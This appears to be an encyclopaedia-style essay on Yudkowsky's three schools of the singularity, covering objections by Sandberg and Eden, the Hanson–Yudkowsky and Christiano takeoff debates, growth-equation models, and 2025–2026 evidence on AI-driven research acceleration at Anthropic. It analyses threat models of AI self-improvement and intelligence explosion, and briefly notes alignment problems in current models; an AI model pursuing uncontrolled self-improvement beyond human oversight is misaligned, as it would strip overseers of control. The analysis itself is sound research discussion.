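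### Objections to the classification

Before Yudkowsky, Bostrom had divided Vinge's concept of the singularity into Verticality (progress so fast that its curve looks almost vertical), Superintelligence and Unpredictability in his 1998 comment. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, credits Bostrom with first noting the three main groups of meanings and cites Yudkowsky's essay as a later discussion of them. Yudkowsky had contributed to the same collection as Bostrom, but his essay on the three schools doesn't mention it.

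Unlike Yudkowsky's schools, however, Bostrom's three items are parts of one position, and he thought Vinge believed them all. Bostrom's Superintelligence is something that may come to exist, whereas Yudkowsky's third school offers an argument about how it would arise and how fast. Yudkowsky also added the distinction between core and strong claims, which is needed to say that the schools agree in their core claims but conflict in their strong ones.

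The list of three is also short. Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature.

| Meaning | What it refers to | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, with economic and social change following | Kurzweil, Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Flake |
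| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
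| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth on an S-curve passes its fastest moment and starts to slow | Extropian FAQ, Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time | Few, if any |

The three-way division loses nothing by omitting some of the extra six. Hardly anyone believes in infinite progress, and self-improving technology is already part of the core claim of Accelerating Change. Sandberg took the emergence of superintelligence from the website of Yudkowsky's institute, but it is an event with no accompanying argument, so it fails Yudkowsky's test for a thesis.

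The complexity disaster passes that test, because it has a premise about interconnection and a conclusion about a crisis. Yudkowsky left it out without giving a reason. Sandberg's survey also gives a good reason to find the inflexion point interesting, which Yudkowsky said was lacking. If nature holds only a limited number of useful facts, and each discovery makes the next one harder, then growth must slow. The inflexion point would then fall within a very brief transition from almost no technology to nearly all possible technology. Even so, Sandberg concludes that the three major groupings are the same as Yudkowsky's: accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion.

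The opposite complaint is that the essay separates ideas that belong together. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the Sapience Project think tank, Eden (2016) cites Yudkowsky's essay but finds that all careful accounts of a Singularity by the middle of the century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Eden uses the event horizon of a black hole to explain the discontinuity, so Vinge's thesis becomes one part of a single concept.

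This describes what the accounts have in common, whereas Yudkowsky was sorting the reasons people give for them. Eden's own discussion also gives a reason to keep the three ingredients separate. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because he thinks superintelligence would be no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier leaps in complexity. Eden calls this a powerful counterargument.

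Eden's other division separates scenarios in which machines become superintelligent from those in which enhanced humans do. Writers usually present the machine scenario as a grave threat and the human one as a triumph, and Eden blames confusion between the two for much of the bad debate. Yudkowsky's schools lack this distinction. His core claim for the Intelligence Explosion even uses people with brain-computer interfaces as its example, though his strong claim, which describes progress at the speed of transistors, fits only machines.

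The three schools work better as names for arguments than as labels for people, and the essay's lists of advocates are its weakest part. When the Singularity Institute drafted an FAQ that used Yudkowsky's schools to explain the word "Singularity", a commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft* objected that many versions of the Singularity are hybrids. Kurzweil, for instance, gives AI a major role and makes claims about prediction that are close to Vinge's. Vinge mixes the theses too. But we should expect hybrids if the core claims support each other, and a person can hold all three without being confused. A problem arises only when someone combines strong claims that conflict, as Kurzweil does when he extends his curve through an intelligence explosion.

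Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reports that, after Kurzweil announced a "Singularity University", the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov said competing interpretations had left the word "Singularity" with no useful meaning. Anissimov felt closer to Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion because he thought superintelligence would have a huge impact whether the rest of technology was speeding up or standing still. In a debate on Gizmodo, one participant wanted to drop the word unless something really goes to infinity. Vinge had conceded in 1998 that the suggestion of infinity was probably the term's greatest weakness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom declined to write about the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under the term.

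These objections to the word "Singularity" do little to undermine the three-way division, since Anissimov needed the names of the schools to say what he believed.

### "Event horizon" in 2025

Two heads of AI companies have since made statements that test the distinction. On 23 February 2025 Elon Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further, opening his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

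Vinge's comparison with a black hole relied on nobody outside being able to see past the event horizon, but an event horizon is also a point of no return. Fortune (2025) explained Altman's horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, an idea that belongs to the Intelligence Explosion school. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Vinge's 1983 remark that the transition would be as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. A few sentences later he treats the event horizon as a point of no return, after which AI can keep improving itself without people.

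Klainerman doubts that AI has reached that point. He grants that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has improved algorithms used to train its own language model, and that a program called the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and can thereby get better at rewriting it. But he says neither comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Both systems date from 2025, so they are poor evidence of what AI could do by the time he wrote, in October 2026. Still, self-sustaining acceleration is the right test for Yudkowsky's strong claim, which requires each improvement to lead to more than one other. A system that helps to improve itself could still fall well short of that.

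To judge whether the world had passed the event horizon in Vinge's sense, one would have to ask whether forecasts were failing and life had become strange, because evidence about self-improvement would not show it. Altman reports that, so far, things are "much less weird" than they seem like they should be. He also forecasts that the scientific insights behind OpenAI's recent models "will take us very far". He was describing a world that had not yet reached Vinge's event horizon.

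## The same disagreements in takeoff debates and growth models

Apart from Sandberg and Eden, the writers who clearly used Yudkowsky's essay came from his own circle. The encyclopaedia entry on the Singularity at LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, is based on the three schools and notes that the site broadly focuses on the Intelligence Explosion. The Singularity Institute's *FAI FAQ draft* also cites the essay, but puts the Intelligence Explosion first. One reader of the draft objected to its picture of a machine that overtakes human designers and then takes off. The reader argued that people already use computers to design computers, so the human share of the work should shrink gradually, producing a different growth curve.

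Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky, separated the theses without using his essay's labels. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), they argue for an intelligence explosion without assuming that Moore's Law will continue or that technology follows exponential trends, so their argument could hold even if all of Kurzweil's curves turned out to be wrong.

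### Takeoff debates

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent November and December 2008 arguing on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson saw in the history of growth long steady stretches broken by rare jumps to a faster mode: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. He inferred that another jump would be substantially overdue within a century. It would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month. Most people would call that an explosion, but Hanson doubted that a single machine would cause it. He put the chance of one hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent.

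Yudkowsky answered with his 2007 example about Moore's Law. He did not cite the essay, but this time he named Kurzweil as the person extending the curve too far. He argued that it is safer to extend a trend while its cause stays in place, as from 2008 to 2015, than to extend it past superintelligence, which replaces the cause. He said progress ought to speed up if engineers thought a million times faster, but he would not say what the new doubling time would be.

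Both arguments have weaknesses. Hanson generalised from only four transitions, and he himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky's argument is hard to fault within its limits, but it yields no number that anyone could check. Hanson complained that earlier accounts of a hard takeoff were "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of growth economics.

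Hanson also cited a historical case of a local feedback loop that failed. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools to help it build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community rather than one team. Yudkowsky thought an AI would differ from Engelbart's team in how quickly its output became its input. A better mouse did little for the brains of the people designing the next one, whereas an AI could work directly on its own thinking.

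In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to turn this into a question for economists: how much further improvement does a mind get back when it invests its intelligence in improving itself? The reference list omits the 2007 essay, but he keeps one of its distinctions, warning readers not to confuse the intelligence explosion with a general speedup of the economy. He uses the chain reaction's *k* to describe three outcomes:

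- Well below 1, the process fizzles, and millions of artificial John von Neumanns achieve little more than one.
- Slightly above 1, it "combusts". AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, a view he attributes roughly to Hanson.
- Far above 1, the first AI to get sustained returns explodes.

He also adds the effect of delay, which the essay lacked. The first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late. Without them, *k* would have been only 0.9946. Had the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster. Similarly, an AI that must wait for a new chip factory would improve more slowly than one that rewrites its own software.

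Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, debated this question with Yudkowsky in 2021, in *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*. Neither argued in terms of the three schools, and Christiano doesn't fit into them. He reasons that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, so the speedup should be visible well before then. In 2018 he had predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano expects both smooth trends and an explosion, because he expects the trend itself to steepen. Yudkowsky expected some decisive abilities to arrive abruptly and doubted that output figures would give much warning.

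Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on one bet, about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In early 2022 Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is only slight evidence and concerns a single ability.

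### One equation for both arguments

A simple growth model has room for both Hanson's extrapolation and Yudkowsky's feedback:

X' = gX^φ

X is the level of technology, or of economic output, and X' is how fast it rises. The constant *g* sets the initial pace. The growth exponent φ determines how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. The percentage growth rate is gX^(φ−1), so it falls over time if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ equals 1, and rises if φ is above 1. The table starts with X = 1 and *g* = 0.07.

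| φ | First doubling | Second doubling | X after 5 years | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.8 years | 16.7 years | 1.38 | Each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 9.9 years | 9.9 years | 1.42 | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 8.4 years | 5.9 years | 1.47 | Infinite after 28.6 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. On the curve Yudkowsky described in 1996, each doubling took half as long as the last, so φ was 2. The table also shows why early data do little to distinguish the three curves. After five years the curves are only a few percent apart, and real measurements are rarely that precise.

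Nothing real becomes infinite, so any model with φ above 1 must fail at some point. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) rules out faster-than-exponential growth and takes exponential growth as the obvious alternative. It notes that a savings account paying 1 percent also grows exponentially, without any "wealth explosion". But a process can grow faster than exponentially for a while and then stop. With φ = 1.5, X reaches 100 in about 26 years, before the model becomes infinite, compared with 66 years with φ = 1.

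In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted this kind of equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. He obtained a φ of about 1.55 and a median date of 2047 for infinite output, though he did not take the infinity literally. The fit supports the core claim of Accelerating Change, since growth has sped up over millennia, but it is much weaker as a forecast. The early figures are largely guesswork, and growth has not accelerated over the last half century as the curve requires. The equation also doesn't include any change in who does the research.

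Forethought, a research nonprofit, studied that change in 2025. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what happens if AI takes over all research on AI software while the supply of chips stays fixed. Their key parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With a fixed human staff, this gives φ = 1 − 1/*r*. Once AI does the research, better software also means more or better researchers on the same chips. If research effort rises in proportion to X, the exponent increases by 1, to 2 − 1/*r*.

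Davidson and Tom Houlden's follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, uses a central estimate of *r* = 1.2, so closing the loop raises φ from 0.17 to 1.17. This illustrates Yudkowsky's objection to Kurzweil, since a curve fitted to the work of human researchers has the wrong exponent for the period after them. But 1.17 is only just above the threshold of 1, and each doubling would take 11 percent less time than the last. Their range for *r*, 0.4 to 3.6, gives a φ between −0.5 and 1.7, which covers both a fizzle and a violent explosion. Allowing for limits on how good software can get, they estimate about a 60 percent chance of more than three years' progress in under one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' progress in that time.

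The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, extrapolates up to a milestone and models feedback after it. The milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) includes an extrapolation simple enough to work by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies 2 times as fast, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If the present speedup were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would slip only to spring 2030. The assumed doubling time matters more, since doubling it to ten months also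 moves the 2028 date to 2030.

An August update to the full model added the time needed to retrain an AI model after someone finds a better algorithm. Including this delay, which recalls the delayed neutrons, slowed the predicted takeoff somewhat. The full model still leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips, which would speed up the takeoff.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved considerably. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid 2028. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but dates that shift by years lack the "fair precision" that the strong Accelerating Change claim requires.

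The main model has 33 parameters, and some of the disagreement may come from its complexity. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a model with eight. This model does not assume full coding automation or superhuman judgement about research. In its median forecast, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research by late 2032, and in most runs, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

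### Diminishing returns

In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Hanson objected that people usually make the easiest and most valuable improvements first. A mind that has improved itself is more capable, but its next improvement is harder, and the extra ability may not be enough. The term −1/*r* in the equation for software represents this increasing difficulty. If *r* is below 1, φ stays below 1 even when AI does all the work.

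The philosopher David Thorstad develops the objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He takes his definition of a singularity from Eden and colleagues, not from Yudkowsky's schools. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest step in a process limits the whole process, and that vast increases in computing power have produced much more modest gains in ability. Moore's Law illustrates the first point. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

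These figures can support a feedback loop, even though they seem to rule one out. An 18-fold increase in researchers is 4.2 doublings. Over the same four decades or so, chip density doubled about 20 times, or nearly five times for each doubling of researchers. Ideas did get harder to find, but far more slowly than chips improved. If designers' productivity rose in proportion to chip density, the loop would easily pass the threshold.

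Thorstad's third point matters most. Yudkowsky himself notes that exponential growth in computing power raises a chess program's rating only linearly. He replies that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more natural selection. He calls this "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. The chess rating scale is also a problem, because each equal increase in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. The argument depends on how much more AI research a better AI gets done, and neither chess ratings nor brains measure that.

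The slowest step in AI research may be running experiments, which need scarce chips. Estimates of how much this matters vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about 5 times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8 times. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had suggested that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or around 40 times if that uplift was the 4x in the title.

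### The 2022 verdict and the evidence since

The 2022 LessWrong post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* reproduces the essay's claims in full and finds Accelerating Change and Event Horizon the most accurate. It accepts that AI models suddenly gain abilities as they grow, but argues that each jump opens up one kind of task without setting off a chain of further jumps. Its main argument against a fast explosion is that ordinary computers must use a minimum amount of energy for each irreversible operation, so an AI would have to acquire power plants and hardware, which takes years.

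Commenters disputed nearly every step of the post's argument. One argued that physical limits are so many orders of magnitude above present computers that they rule out almost nothing, and asked whether an intelligence explosion that took a week instead of a day would no longer count as one. Another noted that an AI might find a design that makes better use of each unit of computing power. A third said that nobody could hold a retrospective on something that had not happened. The post supports Event Horizon with the claim that chimpanzees cannot understand humans, which is close to the goldfish comparison that Hanson disputed in 1998. The strong form of Event Horizon concerns only the world after smarter-than-human minds exist, so 2022 was too early to confirm it.

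The most useful comment distinguished "zoom", in which AI speeds up AI research by helping people, from "foom", in which AI improves itself without them. Another commenter pointed out that in 2022 no publicly known model could improve itself fully automatically, so the verdict against the Intelligence Explosion came before any AI was known to do this.

More recent measurements support the core claim of Accelerating Change. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the growth rate changing in April 2024. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the index at 161, rising by 15 points a year.

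The same record fits poorly with the strong claim, because anyone who extended the curve in early 2024 would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed. The 2024 speedup is weak evidence about self-improvement, since it roughly coincided with "reasoning" models and more reinforcement learning (training by reward), which is the kind of change in method Kurzweil describes.

Better evidence of feedback comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts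 for perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration. When it included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the crucial inference that AI caused the faster progress.

A doubled pace could reflect a feedback loop that has begun, but it could also be a one-off gain. One doubling can't show that φ is above 1. For that, the pace would have to keep rising as the models improved, without a matching rise in staff or chips. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

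Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. If Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and given no help with the rest, the remaining 74 percent would have limited the speedup to about 1.35 times. So if METR's estimate is right, much of the gain must come from AI helping with work that people lead. Such help is zoom, and it looks like the gradual shift that the FAQ's reader expected.

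How near AI is to closing the loop depends on the stage of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced about 20 percent of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. Choosing what to try next is harder. In an internal Anthropic test described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

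A later result suggests the same. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary findings by P-Zero Research that, on tasks whose results can be checked, Claude Opus 5 matches "expert humans" in research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. This matters when chips for experiments are scarce, because better choices get more progress from the same hardware. But matching experts on checkable tasks does not show that a model can improve its own successor.

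One of the update's authors thinks it plausible that the models' alignment and "epistemics" (how well they judge what is true), rather than their technical skill, will hold back the Automated Coder. Problems with both have already reduced how much AI helps programmers. If alignment and epistemics improve more slowly than technical skill, that help could also grow more slowly.
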